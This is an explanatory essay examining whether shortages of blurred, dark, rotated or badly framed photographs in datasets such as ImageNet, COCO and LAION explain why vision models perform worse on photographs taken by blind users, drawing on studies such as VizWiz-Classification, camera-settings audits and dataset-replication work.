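# Do Clean Training Photographs Make Vision Models Fail on Real-World Ones?

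## The argument and what would have to be true for it to hold

Computer vision models take an image and return the name of an object in it, the object's position, or a sentence describing the image. Blind and low-vision people use them through phone apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI to find out what is in a packet or a tin. Their photographs are often blurred, tilted or badly aimed because they cannot check the picture. Critics have argued for about a decade that models make mistakes on such photographs because their training images are mostly sharp, well lit and well framed.

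A blurred photograph taken by a blind person shows a can of Great Value light red kidney beans. Sighted researchers could still identify the brand, the product and the variety. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, gave the photograph to four vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the beans correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described sliced strawberries in syrup. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B got the brand right but called the contents tomato soup, and Molmo 72B, from the Allen Institute for AI, described turkey chili. A person who cannot see the can has no easy way to tell which caption is right.

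Garg and colleagues object to the usual remedy of asking blind users for better photographs. They want future datasets to treat variation in image quality as "a central design consideration", unlike ImageNet and MS COCO, which in their view consist overwhelmingly of high-quality images. They also hypothesize that all four VLMs do poorly on blurred images because they learned from sharp ones and never learned to handle blur.

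ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. A yearly competition used a subset with 1,000 object categories to train and rank models, and it became the standard benchmark for object recognition, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). MS COCO, described in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), is smaller, with 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes in which workers outlined objects of 91 types. Lin, Maire and colleagues built it for finding objects among other objects, and looked for pictures that were not neatly composed around one subject.

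*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) gives an early form of the argument. People who share photographs online often take several shots of the same thing and upload the best one, so a dataset gathered from photo-sharing sites leaves out the rejected shots. Researchers then usually test the model on a held-out part of the same dataset, so the reported accuracy measures performance only on similarly good photographs. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) adds that the makers of popular datasets typically also filtered out images they considered too poor.

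In 2016, Vasiljevic and colleagues studied a network trained on ImageNet, and they could retrain it themselves. The recent version of the argument is about current VLMs, which learn largely from web-scale datasets of hundreds of millions or more image-text pairs, gathered from the web with automatic filtering. The companies behind GPT-4.1 and Gemini do not disclose their datasets. The complaint about ImageNet and MS COCO therefore applies to these models only if web-scale datasets share the same shortage. They may well do so, since uploaders choose their best shots on the open web too. But even if only one photograph in a hundred were blurred, a collection of a billion would hold ten million blurred photographs, about seven times as many images as the whole 1,000-category ImageNet subset.

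### Terms

Training sets a model's millions or billions of internal numbers. Software feeds the model an image, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of training images. This procedure doesn't directly reward correct answers on kinds of image that the collection lacks. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller or more specific set of images. Data augmentation alters the training images at random, by cropping, recolouring or blurring them, so that the model sees more variation than the collection contains.

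A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model is trained on and the images it is tested on. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural when the test images are unmodified and synthetic when researchers create it by altering existing images. Blur or noise that software adds to a finished image is a synthetic corruption.

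Capture conditions are everything about how someone takes a photograph that affects the image but not what is in the scene: light, focus, camera settings, steadiness, aim and orientation. A quality flaw is a visible defect that results from them. Chiu and colleagues worked with images from VizWiz, an app through which blind people sent photographs to remote helpers, and asked crowdworkers to look for six flaws:

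- blur;
- too bright;
- too dark;
- obstruction, such as a finger over the lens;
- bad framing, where part of a necessary item is missing from the picture;
- rotation, where the viewer would have to turn the image to see it properly.

A photograph counts as flawed if at least one flaw has been noted in it, and as clean otherwise. The boundary depends on who labels the photographs and how many of them must agree. Chiu and colleagues had five workers label each image and accepted a flaw if two of them reported it. Garg and colleagues required four or five when they selected their low-quality images. They found the workers' votes on rotation unreliable, so they instead counted an image as rotated if the product was more than 45 degrees from its natural axis.

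Effective robustness needs a little more explanation. A model's raw score on flawed photographs mixes its general ability with its resistance to the shift, and Taori and colleagues proposed a way to separate them. They take many ordinary models, plot each one's accuracy on a standard test against its accuracy on the shifted test, and fit a trend line on a rescaled axis. Effective robustness is a model's distance above that line:

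ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the value of acc₂ that the trend predicts from acc₁.

In an invented example, the trend predicts 50% accuracy on flawed photographs for a model that scores 70% on clean ones, and 62% for a model that scores 80%. Model A scores 80% on clean photographs and 62% on flawed ones, so its effective robustness is zero. Model B scores 70% and 58%, so its effective robustness is 8 points. B has higher effective robustness, but a blind user should choose A because it is more accurate on both kinds of photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on shifted data, here the flawed photographs, when someone modifies a model. If an engineer had made B by modifying A, its relative robustness would be 58 − 62, or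 −4 points.

The trend line also depends on which models define it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the measure usually relies on a single standard test, and fits separate lines for models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, another photograph collection. A model trained on other images may sit above the ImageNet line partly because the ImageNet test differs from its training data, which lowers its expected score.

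### Three claims in one

The argument holds only if the datasets lack variation in image quality, models fail on flawed photographs, and the lack of variation causes those failures. Either of the first two conditions can be true without the other. A dataset might contain almost no blurred photographs while the models trained on it still handle blur well, or models might fail on dark photographs despite having been trained on many of them.

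The claim that datasets lack variation may be true of some datasets and flaws but not others. A dataset could contain few blurred photographs but many off-centre ones. It also matters whether the critic means that flawed photographs are a small share of the dataset or few in number, as the billion-image collection shows.

Whether a model fails on flawed photographs depends on the comparison. It may do worse on them than on clean photographs by the same photographers, worse than on web photographs, or worse than sighted people looking at the same pictures. Only the first comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the flaws. The last shows how much room the model has to improve.

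The causal claim matters most in practice, because anyone who proposes collecting flawed photographs for training assumes that they will improve models. If something else causes the errors, the new images could still make a useful test, but training on them would waste money.

### Rival explanations

The flaw may have destroyed the information. Blur averages the light from neighbouring parts of a scene, which wipes out fine detail before coarse detail, so a flavour name in small print disappears while a large logo survives. Bad framing leaves out part of the label. This explanation is quite strong for heavily blurred photographs but weak for rotated ones, because rotation removes nothing important.

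Researchers usually check that a photograph contains enough information by testing whether people can still identify its contents. Chiu and colleagues gave their workers a button to flag photographs too poor to recognise, and Garg and colleagues dropped any image that three or more of the five workers had flagged. This safeguard is good but imperfect, because the researchers who then named the products could consult the workers' captions and search for packaging online. For the kidney beans, GPT-4.1's correct caption is more direct evidence that enough of the label was still legible.

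Photographs by blind people differ from web photographs in more than sharpness, and differences in objects or viewpoints may also cause errors. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) examined CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and treated image content, image quality and wording as separate possible sources of error. Guide canes and Braille displays are missing from popular benchmarks, and blind users may describe a thing as "plastic" where a sighted person would say "yellow". A sharp photograph can also be unusual because of its viewpoint or the object's position, as when a chair is lying on its side. The test set ObjectNet includes such photographs, because paid workers photographed household objects in varied rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds.

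Sometimes the labels do not match. ImageNet allows one label per image, although many photographs contain several of its categories, and some categories are near-synonyms. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) gives the example of a photograph that shows both a table lamp and a lampshade. Under a single-label rule, a model that correctly names one object is marked wrong if the label names the other. Cluttered photographs lead to more of these errors, whatever their quality. Bafghi and Gurari allow several labels per image and count any of them as correct.

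Finally, the fault may lie in the architecture (the fixed design of the network) or in the preprocessing (the steps that prepare an image before it reaches the network). *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) traces one such fault to subsampling, in which a network keeps only some of the responses it computes at a stage, such as every second one. Many networks do this. A detector might respond only when a handle sits exactly at its centre. A network that keeps only the responses at even-numbered pixels will discard this one if a slight camera movement shifts the handle from an even-numbered pixel to an odd-numbered one. The output can then change even though the picture looks the same to a person.

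Preprocessing can cause a simpler problem. A common routine resizes the photograph and keeps only a central square, which may cut out an off-center object before the image reaches the model. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) raised a related objection to the original ObjectNet test, in which researchers gave whole cluttered scenes to models built to name a single object.

This last explanation is hard to separate from the argument about data. *Corner Cases* (2025) observes that people tend to put the thing they care about in the middle of the frame, and the central crop relies on that habit. On a collection full of off-centre objects, the crop would have reduced accuracy from the start, giving engineers a reason to drop it. For failures over framing, the clean dataset and the bad crop may therefore be two parts of the same cause.

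### Which study can test which claim

No single kind of study reaches all three claims.

| Kind of study | What the researchers compare | Claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit | Camera settings or human quality labels across a collection | The datasets lack quality variation | Whether the shortage affects any model |
| Test on found photographs | Accuracy on clean and flawed photographs that people took for their own purposes | Models fail on flawed photographs | Whether objects, viewpoints or labels differ along with the flaws |
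| Controlled camera | Accuracy on the same scene under different light or settings | Models fail, with objects and viewpoint held fixed | Whether other training images would have prevented it |
| Software degradation and retraining | A model before and after it learns from synthetic corruptions | The lack causes the failure | Whether real flaws behave like computed ones |
| Comparison of training collections | Models that learned from different datasets | The lack causes the failure | Which of the many differences between the datasets matters |

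Audits often rely on Exif metadata, the shutter speed, aperture, ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting) and similar values that a camera stores in the image file. Researchers can use it to survey millions of photographs without looking at them, but many files have lost it, and it does not show whether the photographer's hand shook or an object was half out of the frame. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) remarked that research on dataset bias had mostly neglected the camera.

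The clearest evidence about the effect of the photograph itself comes from photographing the same objects with different camera settings. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) put a camera on a tripod in a blacked-out room, lit a table with two LED panels, and photographed the same objects at different combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO. If a model identifies a cup in one picture but not in the next, neither the cup nor its label can be the reason. Very dark or washed-out pictures may have lost information, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos also tested people.

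Even this design tests only half of the causal claim. It can show that a change in exposure produces an error, but not that the model would have coped had its training images been different. Testing that requires changing the training images. Software can easily blur a million photographs while leaving their objects and labels unchanged, but Chiu and colleagues argue that computed distortions miss much of what goes wrong in practice, from camera hardware to shake to obstructions. Comparing models trained on different collections uses real photographs, but two collections rarely differ in image quality alone. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) illustrates one way to reduce this problem. It varies the size of a training set while keeping its mix of images constant, which helps separate the benefit of more images from the benefit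 of more varied ones.

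## What the training photographs are like

The photographs in ImageNet and MS COCO were collected in quite different ways, so the complaint that they vary too little in quality should be checked separately for each dataset.

### How ImageNet's makers chose images

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) started from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms. They sent each set of synonyms as queries to several image search engines. An engine usually returned a few hundred to a thousand images per query. To get more, they added words from broader categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average, from which they hoped to keep 500 to 1,000.

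Most candidate images showed the wrong thing. Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image search at around 10%. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a later search of user tags on the photo-sharing site Flickr, which produced 1.45 million candidates for 100 ImageNet categories. The labels on these images were right only 10% to 50% of the time.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of candidate images with the category's definition and a Wikipedia link, and selected the images that contained the object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query had already fixed the label, so the workers could only accept or reject it. Several workers judged each image, and Deng and colleagues kept the images that a convincing majority accepted. They required more agreement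 for harder categories. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that an image showed a cat, but only 83% confidence that it showed a Burmese cat.

ImageNet's curation was mostly about labels, and nobody asked the workers whether a photograph was sharp or well lit. Deng and colleagues wanted variety in position, viewpoint and background, so their instructions encouraged workers to accept images with partly hidden objects and cluttered scenes. They use "clean" to mean that the images are correctly labelled, and independent checkers agreed with 99.7% of the labels in a random sample of categories. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) describes ImageNet's goal as illustrating nouns with "high-resolution carefully curated images", but a high-resolution file can still hold a blurred photograph. If ImageNet has few flawed photographs, that is largely a side effect of where the images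 came from and what workers could recognise.

### How COCO's makers chose images

Lin and colleagues tried to avoid what they call iconic images. They give the example of the top image search results for "bike", which show a bicycle in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of a neatly composed photograph. They collected photographs from Flickr, whose contributors they describe as amateurs, because it tends to have fewer iconic images. A search for "dog" still returned mostly large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car". Workers then looked through grids of 128 candidate images and removed the remaining iconic ones.

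COCO's scenes are cluttered. An average COCO image contains 7.7 labelled objects, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet's object-detection images and 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 categories. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single category of object, while more than 60% do in the other two. Kotseruba and Tsotsos add that many COCO objects are small and partly hidden by something else or cut off by the edge of the picture.

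This makes Garg and colleagues' description of COCO as overwhelmingly high-quality hard to accept for framing. The description could still be right about blur and light, since an amateur who uploads a messy kitchen scene has probably checked that the picture came out sharp. COCO's framing problems also differ from those in blind users' photographs, where the missing part often belongs to the object the user wants to identify. In a COCO street scene, a cut-off car may be incidental.

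COCO's scenes were harder for the detectors of the time. Lin and colleagues measured average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. A detector trained on PASCAL scored 29.6 on PASCAL images and 16.9 on COCO images. The same type of detector trained on COCO scored 19.1 on COCO but only 26.8 on PASCAL. They concluded that difficult training images don't always help, and may act as noise if a model is too simple to learn the variation. That detector was far simpler than current networks, so the result is weak evidence about how more varied photographs would affect models today.

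### Object size and position in ImageNet

ImageNet is closer to the critics' description. In a survey of benchmarks, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) write that it overrepresents iconic single-object views. Measurements of object size partly support this. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object fills 35.8% of the picture in the average ImageNet category and 24.1% in the average PASCAL category. But ImageNet has many more categories, and the 537 with the smallest objects also average 24.1%, so it still offers plenty of training images with small objects.

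Deng and colleagues also tested variety by averaging the images of a category, pixel by pixel, into a single picture. If every elephant stood in the same place, the average would look like an elephant, but the more the elephants and backgrounds varied, the closer it would be to a uniform grey, which compresses into a smaller file. They compared four animal categories in ImageNet with those in Caltech101, an earlier collection, and concluded that ImageNet was more diverse.

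This test is useful for judging position and background but not blur. Deng and colleagues shrank the averages to 32 by 32 pixels, and at that size a slightly blurred photograph looks much like a sharp one. A set of badly blurred photographs would also give a smooth average and a small file, which could be mistaken for a sign of variety.

### Where flawed photographs drop out

A photograph goes through up to four stages of selection before it enters one of these datasets. The effects of the first three must mostly be inferred from the procedures, but researchers have measured some effects of the last.

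The first stage is taking the picture. A sighted photographer looks at the screen, turns the camera the right way up and tries again if a finger covers the lens, which prevents much bad framing, accidental rotation and obstruction. Automatic exposure keeps many pictures from being too dark or too bright.

People then choose which photographs to upload, the stage that Vasiljevic and colleagues emphasised. Blur is probably the flaw they reject most often here, because they may notice it only when they compare several shots. Some blurred photographs still get through, since a photographer who has one picture of a rare event may upload it anyway.

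Search ranking mainly affects composition. ImageNet's makers could collect only the top results for each query, and these tend to show centred, unobstructed objects. They used extra queries and translations to reach images that ranked lower for the original word. COCO countered the preference for these iconic views more directly, by searching for pairs of objects.

Voting removes photographs in which workers cannot recognise the object. Severely blurred or dark photographs are likely to fail, but tilted or slightly blurred ones can pass. The effect should be stronger in narrow categories, because a photograph can be sharp enough to show a cat but too blurred to show that it is a Burmese cat. The 1,000-category subset of ImageNet includes 120 dog breeds, so this could affect a fair number of its images.

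Some difficult photographs survived the vote. Russakovsky and colleagues report a check of 2,000 ImageNet images in which workers had drawn boxes around the objects. At least one box was missing in 2.1% of the images, all hard cases in which the object was too small, its boundary was blurry, or there was strong shadow. Workers may have boxed many other blurred objects without trouble, so this figure doesn't estimate how many ImageNet photographs are blurred or dark.

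Web-scale datasets replace the workers' votes with automatic filters, and their makers don't have to search for one category at a time. These datasets could therefore contain a larger share of flawed photographs than ImageNet, but the first two stages still affect them.

### What worker agreement selects for

The best evidence on voting comes from an attempt to rebuild the ImageNet test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new Flickr photographs from a similar upload period and showed each one to at least ten workers in a close copy of the original task. They calculated each image's selection frequency, the fraction of workers who accepted its label. They then made three test sets from the same pool, each with ten images per category, and removed incorrect labels by hand.

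| Test set | How Recht and colleagues chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in model accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | To match the spread of agreement in the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | At random from images that at least 70% of workers accepted | 85% | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The images with the highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

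Accuracy thus varied by about 14 points between test sets from the same source, all with checked labels. The weakest and strongest convolutional networks that Recht and colleagues tested differed by roughly as much, excluding AlexNet, the earliest of them (2012), and models built to match it. How strictly people filter photographs can make a test much easier or harder.

The first row of the table is puzzling because models did far worse on the matched set than on ImageNet's own test images, even though the two sets had almost the same average selection frequency in this experiment (71% for ImageNet's). In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to the small number of votes.

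Suppose that seven out of ten workers accept an image. That vote probably understates how recognisable the image is if it comes from ImageNet, where agreement is generally high, and probably overstates it if it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where many candidates are poor matches. Pairing images by their observed votes therefore matches ImageNet images with Flickr images that are harder to recognise.

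Engstrom and colleagues show the size of this effect in a simplified model. The true selection frequencies in the new test set are a mixture of two distributions, ImageNet's and the unfiltered pool's. ImageNet's distribution has the weight

n / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how agreement is spread in the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, the values that they use for illustration, ten workers give ImageNet's distribution a weight of 10/14, or about 71%. The other 29% follows the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers the weight of ImageNet's distribution rises to about 91%.

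Engstrom and colleagues then collected votes from 40 workers per image on both datasets. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the matched set, so the new images were harder to recognise. They estimated that this difference accounted for 8.1 points of the original 11.7-point drop, leaving 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

These results support part of the critics' case. Votes kept photographs that people recognise easily, and models also classify those photographs more accurately. But a worker may reject an image because the object is tiny, the category is poorly defined or the picture is blurred, and the selection frequency does not separate these reasons. Recht and colleagues say their analysis cannot explain what makes the low-agreement images harder, though they suggest object size, unusual poses and effects such as sepia as possible causes. They do not suggest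 blur, but the experiment does not rule it out.

### Biases that all the datasets may share

Researchers were concerned about narrow image collections before they argued over quality flaws. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. They repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were especially common in Caltech101 and racing cars in ImageNet, while PASCAL showed cars from less standard viewpoints.

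Training on one dataset and testing on another reduced performance sharply. Average precision for recognising whether an image contained a car was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and 27.5% when they came from different ones. A classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4% on ImageNet and 34.4% on the other datasets, while one trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%. The ImageNet classifier still did slightly better on the other datasets, so the smaller drop does not mean that PASCAL was the better training set.

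Torralba and Efros give several likely reasons for the drops. Selection bias is a preference for certain kinds of images, such as street scenes or the results of keyword searches. Capture bias arises because photographers tend to photograph objects in similar ways. Labellers may also use different names for the same thing, and datasets differ in which images are used as examples of what an object is not. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributes to the drops.

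It is also poorly suited to finding a shortage of flawed photographs. Torralba and Efros say that capture bias might be similar across datasets, since most of the images come from the internet. If all 12 collections lacked blurred photographs, the classifier could not use blur to tell them apart, and a model trained on one collection would be tested on few blurred images in another. Measuring a shortage that all the datasets share requires comparing them with something outside the group.

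### What the camera settings show

Kotseruba and Tsotsos tried to collect Exif metadata, which records camera settings, for 13 datasets with about 1.3 billion images in total. They could download 980 million of the images. Only 44.7 million, or 3.3% of the total, had values for shutter speed, aperture and ISO, the three settings they needed. This share varied a great deal between datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Images with all three settings | Share |
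|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.6 million | 59,700 | 3.8% |
| COCO | 164,000 | 68,600 | 41.8% |
| YFCC15M (from Flickr) | 15.4 million | 9.5 million | 61.6% |
| WIT (from Wikipedia) | 26.5 million | 12.1 million | 45.7% |
| LAION-400M (from the open web) | 413.6 million | 5.8 million | 1.4% |
| COYO (from the open web) | 747 million | 15.3 million | 2.1% |
| All 13 datasets | 1.3 billion | 44.7 million | 3.3% |

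Among photographs with Exif data, 72% used automatic exposure and 26% used manual exposure. Automatic exposure here includes modes in which the photographer chooses the aperture or the shutter speed and the camera sets the rest, as well as presets for portraits or landscapes. The settings cluster around a few common values, such as apertures of f/2.8, f/4, f/5.6 and f/8, ISO values of 100, 200 and 400, and shutter speeds of 1/30, 1/60 and 1/125 of a second.

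To compare combinations of settings, Kotseruba and Tsotsos computed an exposure value:

EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

N is the aperture number and t is the shutter time in seconds. Settings with a higher EV suit a brighter scene, and a change of one corresponds to a halving or doubling of the light. A photograph at f/8, 1/125 of a second and ISO 400 has an EV of log₂(8,000) − log₂(4), or about 11. In the researchers' own laboratory, the camera's automatic settings had an EV close to that under lighting like an overcast day's, and about 5 under lighting like twilight.

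Most of the images in the 13 datasets had exposure values typical of well-lit rooms and outdoor scenes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos infer from this and from the frequent use of automatic exposure that most of the photographs are well exposed. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the cameras having set the exposure correctly. Exif data does not directly record how bright the scene was, and settings that work outdoors would give a nearly black picture in a dim room. Automatic exposure can also leave a person in front of a bright window too dark.

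The images with usable settings may not represent the rest, either, since they may come disproportionately from particular sites or kinds of photographer. The analysis leaves out more than 96% of ImageNet's images. ImageNet and COCO together supply less than 0.3% of the 44.7 million usable records, and the four other collections in the table supply about 95%, so the overall figures mainly describe those four. But Kotseruba and Tsotsos also show ImageNet's settings separately and find the same narrow peaks there.

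LAION is a partial exception. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that its images have more varied manual settings and exposures than those of the other datasets. Many openly documented vision models learned from LAION or similar web collections, so a shortage found in ImageNet may be less severe in the training data of current VLMs, at least for exposure.

Exif metadata does not record blur or framing, so the audit offers only hints about them. For example, a shutter speed of 1/30 of a second makes blur from a shaking hand more likely, but a steady photographer can take a sharp picture at that speed.

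Blind people's phones normally set the exposure automatically as well. The VizWiz photographs, many of them blurred or badly framed, could therefore have camera settings much like those of sharp, well-aimed pictures. To compare fairly how common flaws are in the two kinds of collection, people would need to look at the images. Researchers could, for instance, take a random sample from ImageNet, COCO or LAION and have five workers check each image for the six flaws that Chiu and colleagues looked for in VizWiz.

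## Image classifiers on photographs not chosen for quality

Unlike ImageNet, COCO and LAION, VizWiz has human quality labels for its photographs. Blind people took them to find something out, such as what a tin contained, and could not look through several shots to send the sharpest. They waited nearly two minutes for a remote helper to answer. Most sent a question with the picture, and 17% asked only for a description.

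Chiu and colleagues collected labels for 39,181 of these photographs. The most common flaw was bad framing (55.6%), followed by blur (41.0%) and rotation (17.5%). Few photographs were too dark (5.6%), too bright (5.3%) or obstructed (3.6%). At least two of the five workers ticked "no flaws" for 48.4% of the photographs. That share and the share with bad framing add up to 104%, so some photographs have both labels. For example, two workers may see nothing wrong with a picture that the other three consider badly framed.

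People could not recognise the content of 14.8% of the photographs. Blur and bad framing each affected about 71% of those photographs. A fair test of classifiers should mostly leave them out.

### One hundred classifiers on blind people's photographs

Bafghi and Gurari built VizWiz-Classification, a test for image classifiers, from the collection. They searched the workers' captions for the names of ImageNet categories and kept the 15,567 photographs for which at least two of the five captions mentioned the same category. Three workers then marked the objects in most of these images, and a category counted if two of them saw it. The finished test has 8,900 images in 200 categories.

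Requiring two captions to name an object removes most of the photographs that people could not recognise. It also makes the remaining flaws milder than those in the full collection. Blur affects 35% of the labelled test images, compared with 41% of the full collection, and obstruction affects 2.4%, compared with 3.6%. The test therefore probably understates how much flaws reduce a model's performance in everyday use, where a blind person may also send photographs like those removed.

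Bafghi and Gurari ran 100 models on the test. Thirty were trained on ImageNet in the standard way, 60 used methods meant to make them more robust, and 10 were trained on larger datasets. The designs range from AlexNet (2012) to networks from 2022, so the scores are dated, but the models are the kind that the original argument was about.

| Comparison | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet to clean VizWiz photographs | 31.6 points |
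| ImageNet to flawed VizWiz photographs | 41.9 points |
| ImageNet to all VizWiz photographs | 35.9 points |
| Clean to flawed VizWiz photographs | 10.3 points |

Every model scored at least 6.7 points lower on the flawed photographs than on the clean ones. The most accurate model on the test, VOLO, scored 87.0% on ImageNet, 59.7% on clean VizWiz photographs and 51.8% on flawed ones. ResNet-50, a much older and widely used network, scored 76.1%, 47.7% and 37.1% on the same three sets. The averages for the three groups of models were all within 0.3 points of the trend line, so no group had any real effective robustness to the change from clean to flawed photographs.

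The models do fail more often on flawed photographs, as the critics say. Their scores fall 31.6 points from ImageNet on the clean photographs and 41.9 on the flawed ones, so about three quarters of the fall on flawed photographs occurs even without the flaws. Over the whole test, flaws matter even less. If the models had done as well on every photograph as on the clean ones, the average fall would have been 31.6 points instead of 35.9.

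### Photographs that count as both clean and flawed

The three-quarters figure depends on the clean photographs being free of flaws. Bafghi and Gurari had quality labels for 7,147 of the 8,900 images, and they counted 3,949 as clean and 5,193 as flawed. These counts add up to 9,142, so at least 1,995 images must be in both groups. This means that at least two workers noticed a flaw in at least half of the "clean" photographs.

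By Bafghi and Gurari's definitions, these mixed images belong on both sides of the comparison. Their reported accuracies fit better with a different procedure, in which the mixed images count only as clean. In that case the two groups would be separate, and their falls of 31.6 and 41.9 points would average to 36.2, close to the 35.9 reported for all images. If the mixed images counted on both sides, they would need a fall of about 43 points of their own to produce the same overall result. They would then be harder than the average flawed photograph, which is unlikely for pictures that two workers considered fine. (Both calculations assume that the 1,753 images without quality labels are about as hard as the rest.)

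Either way, the mixed images make the gap between clean and flawed photographs look smaller than it is. Suppose their difficulty is halfway between that of photographs with no noted flaw and that of photographs with only flaw labels. If they count only as clean, the corrected gap is about 14 points instead of 10.3, and the fall from ImageNet to the truly clean photographs is about 28 points, two thirds of the fall to flawed photographs. If they count as both clean and flawed, the corrected gap is about 18 points, and the fall to truly clean photographs is just under 60% of the fall to flawed ones.

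Flaws thus probably matter somewhat more than the published averages suggest, but most of the fall still needs another explanation.

### The gap for each flaw

Bafghi and Gurari also compared the clean photographs with those showing each flaw. For each flaw, the last column of the table gives the share of affected photographs whose content people could not recognise. These figures come from the larger collection of Chiu and colleagues, and those for blur and framing are calculated from other percentages they report.

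| Flaw | Test images | Models' average gap from clean photographs | Unrecognisable to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points | just over 40% |
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 points | about 26% |
| Bad framing | 3,755 | 7.5 points | about 19% |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points | just over 40% |
| Rotation | 1,112 | 14.6 points | 8.3% |
| Obstruction | 169 | 17.5 points | just over 40% |

Rotation is the critics' best evidence here. People have little trouble with rotated photographs because they can tilt their heads or turn the picture, but rotation reduces the models' accuracy more than twice as much as blur does. A lack of rotated training photographs would explain this well. So would an architecture with no built-in way to treat a rotated object as the same object, although such a network might still learn to do so from enough rotated examples.

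The small gap for blur is harder to interpret. People often can't tell what a blurred photograph shows, and the caption filter removed many of those photographs. At least two people could still name something in each of the 2,528 blurred test images that remain. These may also include many of the mixed images, which would narrow the gap further.

The figures for dark, bright and obstructed photographs come from few images. For a model that is right 40% of the time, 169 images give a margin of error of about 7 points. Averaging over 100 models doesn't remove this uncertainty, since all of them were tested on the same 169 images. The result for rotation has a much smaller margin, about 3 points.

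Flaws also tend to occur together. A photograph with a finger over the lens may be dark and badly framed too, and the table then includes the whole loss under each of the three flaws. The comparison holds the type of photographer constant but not the object photographed. A tall bottle is probably easier to cut off than a mug, so the badly framed group could contain more bottles.

Gains on synthetic corruptions carried over only partly to real flawed photographs. Among 90 of the models, a gain of 10 points on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet images with computed flaws, was associated with a gain of about 5.6 points on the flawed VizWiz photographs. For blur alone, the gain was about 4.2 points. Bafghi and Gurari list one ResNet-50, trained with two augmentation methods, that scored 17 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C but 3 points lower on flawed VizWiz photographs.

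### Categories and clutter

Part of the 31.6-point fall on clean photographs may come from a difference in categories, because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 and the VizWiz scores cover only 200. The averages don't show whether those 200 are easier or harder than the rest.

The same word can also mean different things in the two collections. Bafghi and Gurari removed some obvious cases, such as "nail", which is a piece of hardware in ImageNet but often refers to a finger in the VizWiz captions. They also removed dog and cat breeds, which ordinary annotators cannot reliably name. But the final list still includes lion, tiger and polar bear. People who use an app to identify things around the house are more likely to photograph a toy or a picture of a tiger than a live one. A model trained on wildlife photographs could fail on a toy tiger even when the photograph is sharp.

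Many of the photographs show several things. About 36% have more than one label, and some have five. Any of these labels counts as correct, so the VizWiz test is more lenient than ImageNet's on this point. The scenes are still difficult, because a model that has learned to name the main object may instead name something in the background that is not among the 200 categories.

The uneven number of images per category seems to matter less. Ten categories appear in more than half of the images, while the rarest 100 appear in only 896. Bafghi and Gurari found that the frequent categories were easier, but accuracy on the common and rare ones was similar to accuracy on the whole test.

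### ObjectNet and deliberately unusual viewpoints

*ObjectNet* shows how far accuracy can fall on photographs taken by sighted people. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, a phone app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations, and an animated box on the screen showed the required position. For nearly all objects, the workers saw no example photographs, so that they would not look for a typical object.

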